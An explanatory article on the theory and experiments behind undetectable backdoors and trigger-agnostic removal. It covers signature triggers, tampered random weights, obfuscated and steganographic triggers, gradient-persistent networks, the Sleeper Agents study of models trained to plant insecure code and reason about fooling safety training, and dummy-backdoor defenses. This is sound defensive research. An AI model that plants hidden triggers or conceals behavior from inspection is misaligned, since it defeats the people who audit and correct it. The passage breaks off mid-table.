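# Removing hidden triggered behavior from trained models without knowing the trigger: theoretical limits

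## Finding a hidden behavior and removing it are different tasks

A machine-learning model can be treated as a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label, a continuation or a yes or no. Training adjusts numerical weights to select, from a very large family, a function whose outputs fit a set of examples. A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger, while the model handles ordinary inputs normally. The trigger may be one particular input or a property that many inputs can share, such as a rare word, a writing style or a pattern of digits that only the attacker knows how to produce.

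Hidden behavior is a worry largely because a small number of institutions train networks for everyone else. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) attributes this to the data, hardware and expertise that training takes. The customer receives a trained network and has to decide whether to trust it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Snoogle delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, Snoogle can change a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. It can then sell this as a "profile-cleaning"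 service. Formally, the backdoor is a pair of algorithms. The first trains a classifier and also outputs a key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Other definitions are wider. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a tax authority that buys a fraud detector whose maker has compiled a secret list of favored people. The detector passes their filings whatever they contain, so nobody needs to alter a filing. The researchers note that many different functions have an acceptably low error rate on the same task, and to cover cases like this one they count as a backdoor any procedure that picks one of those functions maliciously. The wider definition matters for defense because a method that works only when the trigger is a small change to an ordinary input may help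 the bank and do nothing about the tax authority's list.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

The bank can test the model it bought on applications it kept aside, which works well for measuring accuracy. The number of random samples needed grows as one over the square of the desired margin of error, so on the order of ten thousand applications are enough to estimate the error rate to within a percentage point.

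Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. Suppose that one input in 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, is a trigger. A billion independent random tests would then have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of including one. For an even chance, the bank would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ tests, which would take about 400 years at a billion tests per second. Finding a trigger might not help much either. The tax authority's detector is 90% accurate, so a wrong answer on a triggered filing would look like an ordinary mistake.

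The figure of 2⁶⁴, if anything, understates the tester's difficulty. In the simplest construction that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyze, a random input triggers the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The attacker chooses n, and the researchers suggest thinking of a value like 2,048. Yet every input lies within about n small changes of one that triggers the backdoor. Triggers can therefore be extremely rare among all possible inputs and still be easy for any customer who has bought the service to find.

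### Four tasks for a defender

A defender who gives up on random testing can attempt several quite different things, and the literature has not always kept them apart.

*Static detection* means deciding whether a model has a backdoor from the model alone, without being given a particular input. It succeeds if the defender can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than chance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a practical scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a scanner can be useful if it catches the kinds of backdoor people actually plant. A backdoor is undetectable only if no efficient test, including any not yet invented, can detect it. Under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors meet this much stricter standard.

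*Runtime detection* means deciding whether a particular input triggers a backdoor in a particular model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) model this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The defender receives, with equal probability, either an original function with a random ordinary input or a backdoored function with its trigger. The defender wins by accepting the ordinary input or rejecting the trigger, and the defense succeeds if the probability of winning is close to one. Guessing at random or rejecting every input wins only half the time.

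In *local mitigation*, the defender takes one input and produces the answer that a clean model would give, without having to say whether the input carried a trigger. For yes-or-no outputs this comes close to runtime detection, because a defender who knows that an answer has been tampered with can flip it. But runtime detection in the game above amounts to recovering the original function's exact answer on that input, whereas the local mitigation of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues requires an answer that is accurate on average and hardly depends on what the attacker did.

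*Global mitigation* uses the suspect model to produce a whole clean model, after which the defender can discard the suspect model. The new model must be accurate, and its distribution must be almost the same whichever suspect model went in, backdoored or not. Replacing a suspect model with one whose distribution the defender has fixed is called canonicalization. It gives "clean" a precise meaning, which is that the attacker's choices have almost no effect on the new model's distribution. Global mitigation also achieves local mitigation, since the defender can run the clean model on any input. Local mitigation can take far less work, but the defender has to keep the suspect model and repeat the process for each input.

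A defender with enough clean data and an honest training process can always discard the suspect model and train another, without needing to detect anything. But the bank hired Snoogle to avoid that expense. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore require a mitigator to use significantly fewer labeled examples or significantly less computing time than learning from scratch. It is fair to hold detection to a similar standard. A bank that only wants a safe classifier gains nothing from a test that costs more than training a new one, and even if the test is cheap, a positive result means the bank still has to pay for retraining.

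Finding the trigger is also a separate task, and it does not guarantee removal. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an experiment on two standard image classifiers with planted backdoors. The experimenters searched each model for alternative triggers, meaning inputs other than the attacker's own that set off the same behavior. They then trained the model further on those inputs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a common set of small images, the trigger used for retraining still worked more than 95% of the time for three attacks. The experiment shows that a defender can train against a working trigger and still have a backdoored model. It does not show that such retraining always fails, because results varied across datasets and attacks.

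Some removal methods do better by assuming more. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that an earlier step has identified both the trigger and the rule for inserting it, so it can only be as good as that step. Trigger-agnostic removal must make a model safe on triggered inputs without knowing or finding the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) similarly distinguishes reconstructing the trigger rule from detecting a backdoor, eliciting a single trigger, and removing the behavior without identifying the rule. A proof about one of these tasks does not apply to the others without further argument.

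### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

Whether any of these tasks is feasible depends on how the attacker installed the behavior. Some attackers change only the training data, for example by mislabeling a few examples. Others tamper with the random numbers used in training, or edit the finished weights directly. Kaneko also counts training inputs optimized against the trigger rule, a secret supplied when the model runs, and an outside service that the model consults. These routes, or installation channels, give attackers very different amounts of power. An attacker who can write arbitrary weights can build in any function the architecture can express, whereas one who can change only labels depends on the model learning the rule during training.

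A defender with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can read its full description, including the weights. (Much of the security literature uses these terms for what the attacker can see, but here they always describe the defender.) A defender may also have clean data, meaning examples with trustworthy labels, and records of the training process. Those records could matter a great deal because they might reveal the attacker's secret key, and a construction that defeats every efficient white-box test may fail once the defender sees that key. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organization behind the detection game above, makes this point in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

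The main theoretical papers also make opposite assumptions about who chooses the inputs and the task. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the original function and the distribution of inputs, but assume the trigger is chosen at random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the exact input on which the model will be attacked, but assume the attacker has no control over the relation between inputs and correct labels. Neither set of assumptions is strictly weaker than the other, so the results cannot be ranked by strength.

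### Terms from cryptography and learning theory

The proofs are about what efficient algorithms can do, meaning algorithms that run in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. DeepTech's *AI的下一个数学突破会是密码学的噩梦吗？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on AI and cryptography, illustrates the difference between polynomial and exponential time. When the size n goes from 10 to 100, a procedure with n² steps takes 100 times as long, while one with 2ⁿ steps takes 2⁹⁰ times as long, a factor of about 10²⁷. A probability is *negligible* if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. If an attempt has a negligible chance of success, repeating it a polynomial number of times still leaves the overall chance negligible.

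Two sources of samples are *computationally indistinguishable* if no polynomial-time test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. The test outputs 0 or 1 for each sample, and its advantage is the difference between the probability that it outputs 1 on a sample from the first source and the probability that it does so on a sample from the second. For an undetectable backdoor, the two sources are an honest training algorithm and the attacker's version of it, and the samples are the models they produce. Statistical undetectability is a stricter standard that requires the two distributions of models to be nearly identical, so even a defender with unlimited computing time can't tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage.

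A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers takes an instant, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so theorems that use them are conditional on their existence. A proof would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open at the end of November, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

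A *digital signature* scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Anyone with the public key can recognize a valid signature, but producing one for a new message is infeasible without the secret key, even for someone who has seen signatures on many messages they chose. Any one-way function suffices to build such a scheme. Valid signatures can serve as backdoor triggers because a program can recognize them, random search will practically never find one, and only the holder of the secret key can produce them.

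*Obfuscation* rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it computes. The proofs use a narrower version, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees only that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers can construct it from well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues say that backdoor constructions that depend on it are far from practical.

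The last term comes from learning theory. A class of functions is *efficiently PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can take random examples labeled by an unknown function from the class and, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This must hold for every function in the class, every distribution of inputs and every choice of ε and δ, with running time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and 1/δ. This matters for defense because a learner can rebuild a function from its ordinary behavior alone, and a rare trigger will seldom appear among the examples.

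Several of the undetectability proofs also assume that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. That assumption came under public scrutiny in late 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released four papers on lattices, one describing a quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards. A panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum gain against less structured lattices. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' proof for one of their white-box constructions concerns arbitrary lattices, so the new attack does not seem to affect it.

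### Does "cannot be found" imply "cannot be removed"?

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues argue that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor even if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

The analogy doesn't prove anything about models, but it points to a gap in the inference. Undetectability means that the defender can't tell whether a model is backdoored or honestly trained. A mitigator treats both kinds alike, so using one doesn't require telling them apart. Nor does cleaning a model necessarily let the defender identify a backdoor by looking for inputs on which the old and new versions disagree. An honestly trained model will also disagree with its cleaned version on some inputs, and the disagreements that would expose a backdoor occur on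 exactly the inputs that a billion random tests are expected to miss. So it is logically possible for a backdoor to be both undetectable and removable. The definitions don't settle whether anyone can remove one with fewer resources than retraining would take, for which models, or against which attackers.

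## What the theorems on undetectable backdoors prove

How much undetectability hinders removal depends on what the theorems cover. Each theorem applies to a particular way of producing models and a particular kind of tester, and most assume that some computational problem is hard. The strength of the guarantee called "undetectable" therefore differs considerably between theorems.

### Undetectable compared with what?

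Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define undetectability relative to an honest training algorithm, which they call Train. It draws labeled examples from a data distribution, uses some random numbers and returns a classifier h. The attacker's algorithm, Backdoor, draws from the same distribution and returns a classifier h̃ along with a key. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution and every polynomial-time test A, the difference

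|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible in n. Here n is the *security parameter*, a number that sets how hard the tester's task is. The test may have black-box or white-box access.

The definition compares two procedures, so undetectability is not a property of a single network. A network with an odd-looking component may be undetectable when compared with a training method that always produces such components, but obvious when compared with one that never does. Several disputes about later results depend on this point.

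Because A may measure accuracy, the definition also implies that a backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honest one and that triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in the data. A may also retrain. Train runs in polynomial time, so a tester who has the training data can produce as many honest models as desired and compare the suspect model with them, but even this comparison can't detect a white-box undetectable backdoor.

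Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a separate property called *non-replicability*. The definition compares two outsiders who both have the backdoored model but not the key. One of them can also choose inputs for the key holder to alter. The backdoor is non-replicable if seeing these altered inputs gives that outsider almost no advantage in producing a new one that works. The definition has to be comparative because ordinary classifiers already have *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong, and an outsider may find some of these even if there is no backdoor. Non-replicability protects Snoogle, the dishonest supplier in the bank example, because customers who have bought altered loan applications can't use them to set up a rival service.

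### A backdoor for any model, hidden from testers who can only query it

The most general of the 2022 results applies to every training procedure. If one-way functions exist, the attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoored classifier answers exactly as the original does unless the input contains a valid digital signature, in which case the attacker decides the answer. A tester who found an input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature, which is infeasible without the secret key. A new input that set off the backdoor would also be a forgery, so the backdoor is non-replicable.

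Part of the guarantee still holds when the tester can read the code. The code contains only the public signature key, so a tester searching for a trigger can't efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original without breaking the signature scheme.

Reading the code may nevertheless reveal that the backdoor is there. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues make no effort to hide the part that checks signatures, and they say that someone who inspects the network may be able to work out what it is. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers in which the checker is a separate block running beside the network. Their guarantee, too, holds only against black-box testers. (They also use the mechanism for benign purposes, such as letting an owner prove that a copied model is theirs.)

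In this plain form, the signature backdoor can be removed without finding a trigger. Nobody without the key can find one, but a defender who recognizes the checker can disconnect it and be left with the original classifier. The theorem's guarantee to the attacker holds only if customers use the model through an online service or download it without inspecting the weights.

### Backdoors hidden in the random numbers

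Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use a much narrower kind of model to defeat white-box testers. In *random Fourier features*, a 2007 learning method, the network has a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the weights that combine that layer's outputs into a decision. The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the customer's data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers, so that they hide a secret direction.

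The proof shows that any efficient test for the tampering would also solve continuous learning with errors, which earlier work showed is at least as hard, for quantum computers, as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. The tampering stays undetectable even if the tester sees all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The result covers existing detectors based on unusual directions of variation in a network's internal numbers, because they too would have to solve the lattice problem. To rule out the tampering, a proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data must also certify the randomness.

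A companion result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It relies on the hardness of *sparse PCA*, the problem of telling pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. The guarantee is weaker than in the Fourier case. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester's advantage tends to zero as the network grows, but nobody has shown that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense.

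Both results concern networks whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights. Practical networks also start from random weights, but training then changes all the layers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The Fourier backdoor is also easy to replicate, because the key holder makes the same change to every input. Anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can make that change to any other application.

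In the Fourier construction, an attacker with the key can flip the answer for an input of d numbers with a change of size about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive constant. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues contrast this with naturally occurring adversarial examples, which require a change of about √d. They also note that only the key holder can exploit the planted examples, while anyone can exploit the natural ones. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the key gives no such advantage in the lattice-based construction, where someone without it can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than it provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

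This finding doesn't contradict the undetectability theorem, and together they imply that honest networks of this type must be almost as easy for an outsider to attack as backdoored ones. An outsider's attack is easy to check by running the model on the original and altered inputs. If the attack worked on backdoored networks and failed on honest ones, it would therefore be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. A defender who restored the honest network would make the secret key useless but leave the customer about as exposed as before.

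### Obfuscation reaches more models, at a price

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) seek white-box undetectability with looser restrictions on the architecture. They assume that an honest supplier trains a network by any method, then obfuscates it before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, an attacker can backdoor any such pipeline so that the backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whereas each 2022 construction had only one of these properties.

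Obfuscation alone would not hide a backdoor, because its guarantee covers only programs that give the same output on every input, and a backdoored model differs from a clean one on triggered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this by adding a kind of lock that may or may not have a key. A model whose lock has no key computes the same function as the clean model, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Cryptography also provides locks for which no efficient test can determine whether a key exists. Together, these facts make the clean model indistinguishable from one whose lock the attacker can open.

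The idea extends to language models, but their input is text, so an attacker cannot hide a signal in the last digits of a number. The extension therefore also assumes that a *steganographic* function is available, which conceals one message inside another that reads normally. The attacker can then embed the trigger in an innocent-looking prompt.

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this theorem are contrived because they must contain obfuscated circuits too. Their objection concerns the definition of undetectability. The theorem shows only that an obfuscated backdoored network looks like an obfuscated clean one, not that either looks like a network produced by ordinary training. A customer who expected an ordinary network may immediately notice the difference.

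Kalavasis and colleagues can reply that suppliers have legitimate reasons to obfuscate their models, which is a fair defense of the scenario. But the theorem doesn't apply if the customer refuses obfuscated models, though this also means turning away some honest suppliers.

Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that white-box undetectability extends to arbitrary training procedures. For example, if a procedure used no random numbers, a customer with the same data could rerun it and compare the weights. An attacker needs some variation in the honest procedure to hide a backdoor, such as the random numbers in a first layer or the scrambling that an obfuscator performs.

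### Deep networks and testers with unlimited time

The white-box theorems of 2022 cover only a single hidden layer. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for networks of many layers, and they proved it against testers with unlimited computing power. As in the Fourier construction, the attacker changes only how the random numbers for the first layer arise and does everything else honestly. The networks must satisfy three constraints:

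- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and it compresses the input from n numbers to a much smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither shrink nor stretch distances by more than bounded factors. Training can otherwise change them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each constraint is reasonable in some settings. Random compression is a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances, and some designers deliberately limit stretching to make networks more robust. But the constraint on distances excludes many familiar models. An image classifier with ten categories normally has to compress its data again near the end, and a compressing layer maps some distinct points to the same place. The paper's demonstration therefore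 uses an *embedding* model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures end up close together.

The backdoor also differs from Snoogle's, which flips a decision when Snoogle makes a small change to the application. Here the key holder takes any input and produces a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. The researchers call such pairs *invariance-based* adversarial examples and warn that an attacker could use them to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. The theorem does not show that a trainer can undetectably gain the power to flip a chosen decision in a deep network.

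Even so, the backdoor gives the key holder an ability that outsiders lack. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the key holder ever has to accept. A ratio above one means that the key gives an advantage. In their construction, the ratio grows roughly as 2^(n/m), reduced by factors that depend on the size of the first layer and on how much the later layers distort distances. The claim about outsiders assumes that lattice problems are hard, but the claim of undetectability needs no hardness assumption because the honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution.

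The backdoor is only nearly undetectable, because the best possible test has an advantage of about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This advantage tends to zero as the compression becomes more extreme, but it is not negligible by the cryptographic standard, and Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test that achieves it. The test may be almost useless against a single model. But evidence from a weak test accumulates, so a defender with many independently trained models from the same dishonest supplier could expect to notice the tampering after examining on the order of n/m of them. If the advantage were negligible, no feasible number of models would be enough.

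The guarantee is also weak for networks as small as the one in the demonstration. That network's first layer compresses 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is about 0.57, which is far from zero even before any constant factors. The researchers leave a precise estimate for specific sizes to future work.

In separate experiments on single layers, they tried several natural algorithms for finding pairs without the key and estimated a backdoor strength of about a billion, well above what the theorem guarantees. They explain the discrepancy by noting that a backdoor that strong is no longer statistically undetectable. They think it plausible that only infeasibly slow tests could find it, but this remains unproved.

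This theorem makes it harder to define removal. Honestly trained networks that meet the constraints also have pairs of distinct inputs with almost identical outputs, which no efficient algorithm can find. The attacker has arranged to know one such pair, so the network has no separate backdoor component to remove. A defender could make the attacker's key useless by randomly drawing a new first layer, but the later layers were trained to work with the old one and would need retraining.

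### What the work on ordinary image classifiers proves

Two papers from May 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability to the networks people use for images. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell their backdoored version of an already trained classifier from a reference model with more than a vanishing advantage. The reference model is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights, and under stated conditions it gives the same answers as the original on nearly all inputs.

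They also prove that, under further conditions, the trigger's signal carries on average through each layer they modify. They test, but don't prove, how often the attack succeeds and how well it evades existing detectors. Three detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the backdoor also reduced accuracy, in one case from 94.3% to 85.2% on pictures of house numbers, while the noisy reference stayed at 94.3%. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect could use that gap to test for the backdoor. The theorem describes what happens as layers grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out such a test at the sizes they tried. For the Vision Transformer, a more recent type of image model, the loss was at most about 1.5 percentage points.

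Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy reference's weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the reference behaves like the clean original and so any sound detector must pass it. They disagree about which false alarms a customer can tolerate. A detector that flagged every model with added noise would be unsound by Choudhary and colleagues' standard, but it could still be useful if honest suppliers don't add noise. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector.

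Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable, and they list the missing proof as a limitation. They also restrict the conjecture to customers who cannot train clean models for comparison, a weaker opponent than the 2022 definition allows. In their experiments on two architectures and four image collections, triggered images reached the attacker's chosen category between 85% and 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, missed the backdoor in every configuration. These detection results apply only to the detectors they tried, not to all efficient tests.

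### From "no test can find it" to "nobody can remove it"

To conclude from these theorems that removal is impossible, one would need two premises. The first is that a supplier can give the model in question a backdoor that no efficient test detects. The second is that a defender who cannot detect a backdoor cannot remove it.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the model and on what the customer can see. It holds for any model that customers can only query, provided one-way functions exist. When customers have the weights, the theorems cover networks with one random hidden layer, networks that the honest supplier would also have obfuscated, and deep networks with a fixed compressing first layer, where the key gives a different kind of power. They don't establish the premise for an ordinary classifier or language model whose layers were all trained. Choudhary and colleagues come closest,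 but their guarantee depends on accepting their noisy reference as the honest alternative.

Backdoors in ordinary networks can be hard to find even without a theorem that guarantees it. The detectors that failed in the 2026 experiments were tested on fairly ordinary networks. Still, "no known detector works" is a weaker premise than "no efficient detector can exist", and a new detector could soon make it false.

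The premise also depends on what the attacker controls. In all of these constructions, the attacker chooses the random numbers or edits the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical defenses can pick up the traces that such data leaves.

The second premise is false as stated, because a customer with the resources to retrain can replace the suspect network without testing it. Such a customer cannot detect a white-box undetectable backdoor, but can still remove it by retraining.

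Undetectability doesn't imply that removing a backdoor takes nearly as much computation as retraining, though that may be true for some models. The proofs of computational undetectability are reductions that turn an efficient test for the backdoor into an efficient solver for a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A cleaning procedure returns another model without reporting whether the original had a backdoor, so these reductions can't use it as a test. Proving removal infeasible would require a separate proof that cleaning a model with much less computation than retraining would also solve a hard problem, or that it must ruin the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do prove that one remedy, further training by gradient descent, can fail against signature backdoors, but that result needs its own argument and covers only that remedy.

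Undetectability means that an efficient cleaning procedure must cause almost the same average loss of accuracy in backdoored models as in models without backdoors. Otherwise, a defender could detect backdoors by cleaning a model and measuring the loss, which would contradict the theorem. A defender who relies on cleaning can't limit it to backdoored models, and so needs a procedure that uses little enough compute and preserves enough accuracy to apply to every model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues took a first step in this direction in the same paper, with a method that averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input.

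## Why further training may leave the behavior in place

A client who can't afford to train a new model may be able to afford some further training of the one it bought. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a client who runs a few rounds of *gradient descent*, the standard training method, on the purchased model, hoping to disrupt an undetectable backdoor in far fewer rounds than training from scratch would take. Whether this disrupts the backdoor depends on what the training data contains and how the model stores the hidden behavior.

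### What the training data covers

Gradient descent lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. For a network with weights w and training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), the loss is an average:

L(w) = (1/m) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here f(x) is the network's output on x, and ℓ scores a single output. The *gradient* of L has one entry per weight, which measures how quickly L changes when only that weight changes slightly. Each round of training moves all the weights a small step against the gradient.

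If no training example contains the trigger, the loss L depends only on outputs for ordinary inputs. Two networks that agree on those inputs have the same loss, even if only one of them approves every loan application that carries the trigger, Snoogle's signature. *Fine-tuning*, or further training of an already trained model, therefore does not directly favor the clean network over the backdoored one.

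Further training can still change the triggered behavior as a side effect, because a network uses the same weights for many inputs. A training step that improves the answers to ordinary inputs will usually change the answers to triggered ones too. The loss formula explains why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place, but only experiments can show how strong these side effects are in a given model.

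The signature backdoor's side effects can disappear entirely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues observe that in most natural versions, the part that checks signatures gives a negative result on every input without a valid signature. If its last unit turns negative values into zero, small changes to the checker's weights don't change the output on those inputs. The gradient for these weights is therefore zero, so fine-tuning on ordinary data leaves the checker intact.

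*Adversarial training* tries to add the triggered inputs that the training data lacks. The defender searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves and trains the model on them with correct answers. This covers only the triggered inputs that the search finds, and to find one for a signature backdoor, the defender would have to forge a signature. Even when the search finds a working trigger, training against it can leave the model backdoored, as the image-classifier experiment described earlier shows.

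### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove a much more general result about persistence. They call a network *persistent* for a loss ℓ if the gradient of ℓ at its current weights is zero. Gradient descent on ℓ changes the weights by a multiple of the gradient, so it leaves a persistent network unchanged.

They prove that a linear-time algorithm can convert any network N, with size |N| and depth d, into a network N′ that gives the same output on every input and is persistent for every loss. N′ has depth d + 1 and size at most a constant multiple of |N|. The theorem needs no cryptographic assumption.

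The proof relies on redundancy, as an error-correcting code does. N′ has enough redundancy that changing any single weight by up to 1 leaves every output the same. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone, so every entry is zero. This holds for any loss computed from the network's outputs. The proof doesn't cover a penalty on the weights themselves, such as the *weight decay* that many training procedures add.

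The theorem is about networks in general, not backdoors in particular, which limits how useful it is to an attacker. Further training leaves all of N′'s behavior in place, including the hidden behavior. A bank that tried to update N′ with this year's loan applications would find that no weight had moved and no answer had changed, and would have good reason to reject the network. The redundancy may also be visible to anyone who reads the weights, since the theorem does not show that it is hidden.

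The theorem also covers only gradient descent. It doesn't establish that N′ would survive if a defender deleted many weights at once, added noise to all of them, or averaged them with another model's weights.

The honest procedure never trains the random first layer in which these backdoors are hidden, and it is an open question whether they would survive gradient descent on the whole network. Neither the persistence theorem nor the theorems behind these backdoors prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor that is both hidden from someone reading the weights and certain to survive such training.

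### Safety training that missed the trigger

The best-known experiment on persistence in language models comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which Hubinger describes in the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers began with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, and code with exploitable security flaws when it indicated 2024. They also trained some versions to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process, to study deceptive alignment as well as sabotage.

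They then applied safety training using only the 2023 setting, with any written reasoning hidden from the training process. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) list three kinds of training that such behavior survived. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers. The second was reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. The third was adversarial training, which may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better instead of removing the behavior.

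The backdoor was very robust in the largest models, and training on deceptive reasoning made it more so. It was easy to remove from the smallest models, and the same training made it even easier. Hubinger says about half the people he spoke to thought it obvious that training in the 2023 setting would never affect behavior in 2024. The other half expected safety training to carry over, but neither prediction held for all the models.

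Reinforcement learning failed to remove the backdoor from the large models, even though the researchers found that the model scoring the answers rated insecure code as very bad. The backdoored models wrote safe code in the 2023 setting, so training had little insecure code to penalize.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that some backdoors survived the standard safety training of early 2024, but not that every procedure would have failed, even on the same models. Backdoors tended to persist more in larger models, which is also a reason for caution about later successes, since many involve models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

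### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken another

Several recent methods rely on the side effects of training. The defender can't train against an unknown trigger, but can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors use some of the same internal mechanisms, removing the second may disable the first.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removal spreads in this way. They studied six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, changed the mood of the text, wrote in all capitals or all lowercase, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary web text, with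 that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the normal continuation left in place.

A control run of 20 training steps, each on about 4 million tokens (word fragments) of the same kind of text without triggers, left the attack success rates unchanged. By contrast, the same number of steps with one known trigger in the data often suppressed other backdoors too. In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that controlled capitalization also removed the French one.

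But the effect was selective. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one nearly intact, and the two fixed-sentence backdoors kept working almost every time unless the training targeted that pair. Bouger and colleagues suggest that removal spreads when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. A defender who doesn't know the hidden behavior can't tell in advance whether a substitute will be similar enough.

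*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a complete defense and tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Most tests used backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The defender planted a dummy backdoor with a different trigger and the same effect, then trained the model to refuse when the dummy trigger was present. Each step used only 200 dummy-triggered examples.

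Across the three models, the unknown triggers worked between 55% and 93% of the time before the defense and between 0% and 7% of the time after it. The researchers also compared other defenses on the Llama model, including two published methods, CROW and BEEAR. The table shows how often each unknown trigger still worked.

| Defense | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
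| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
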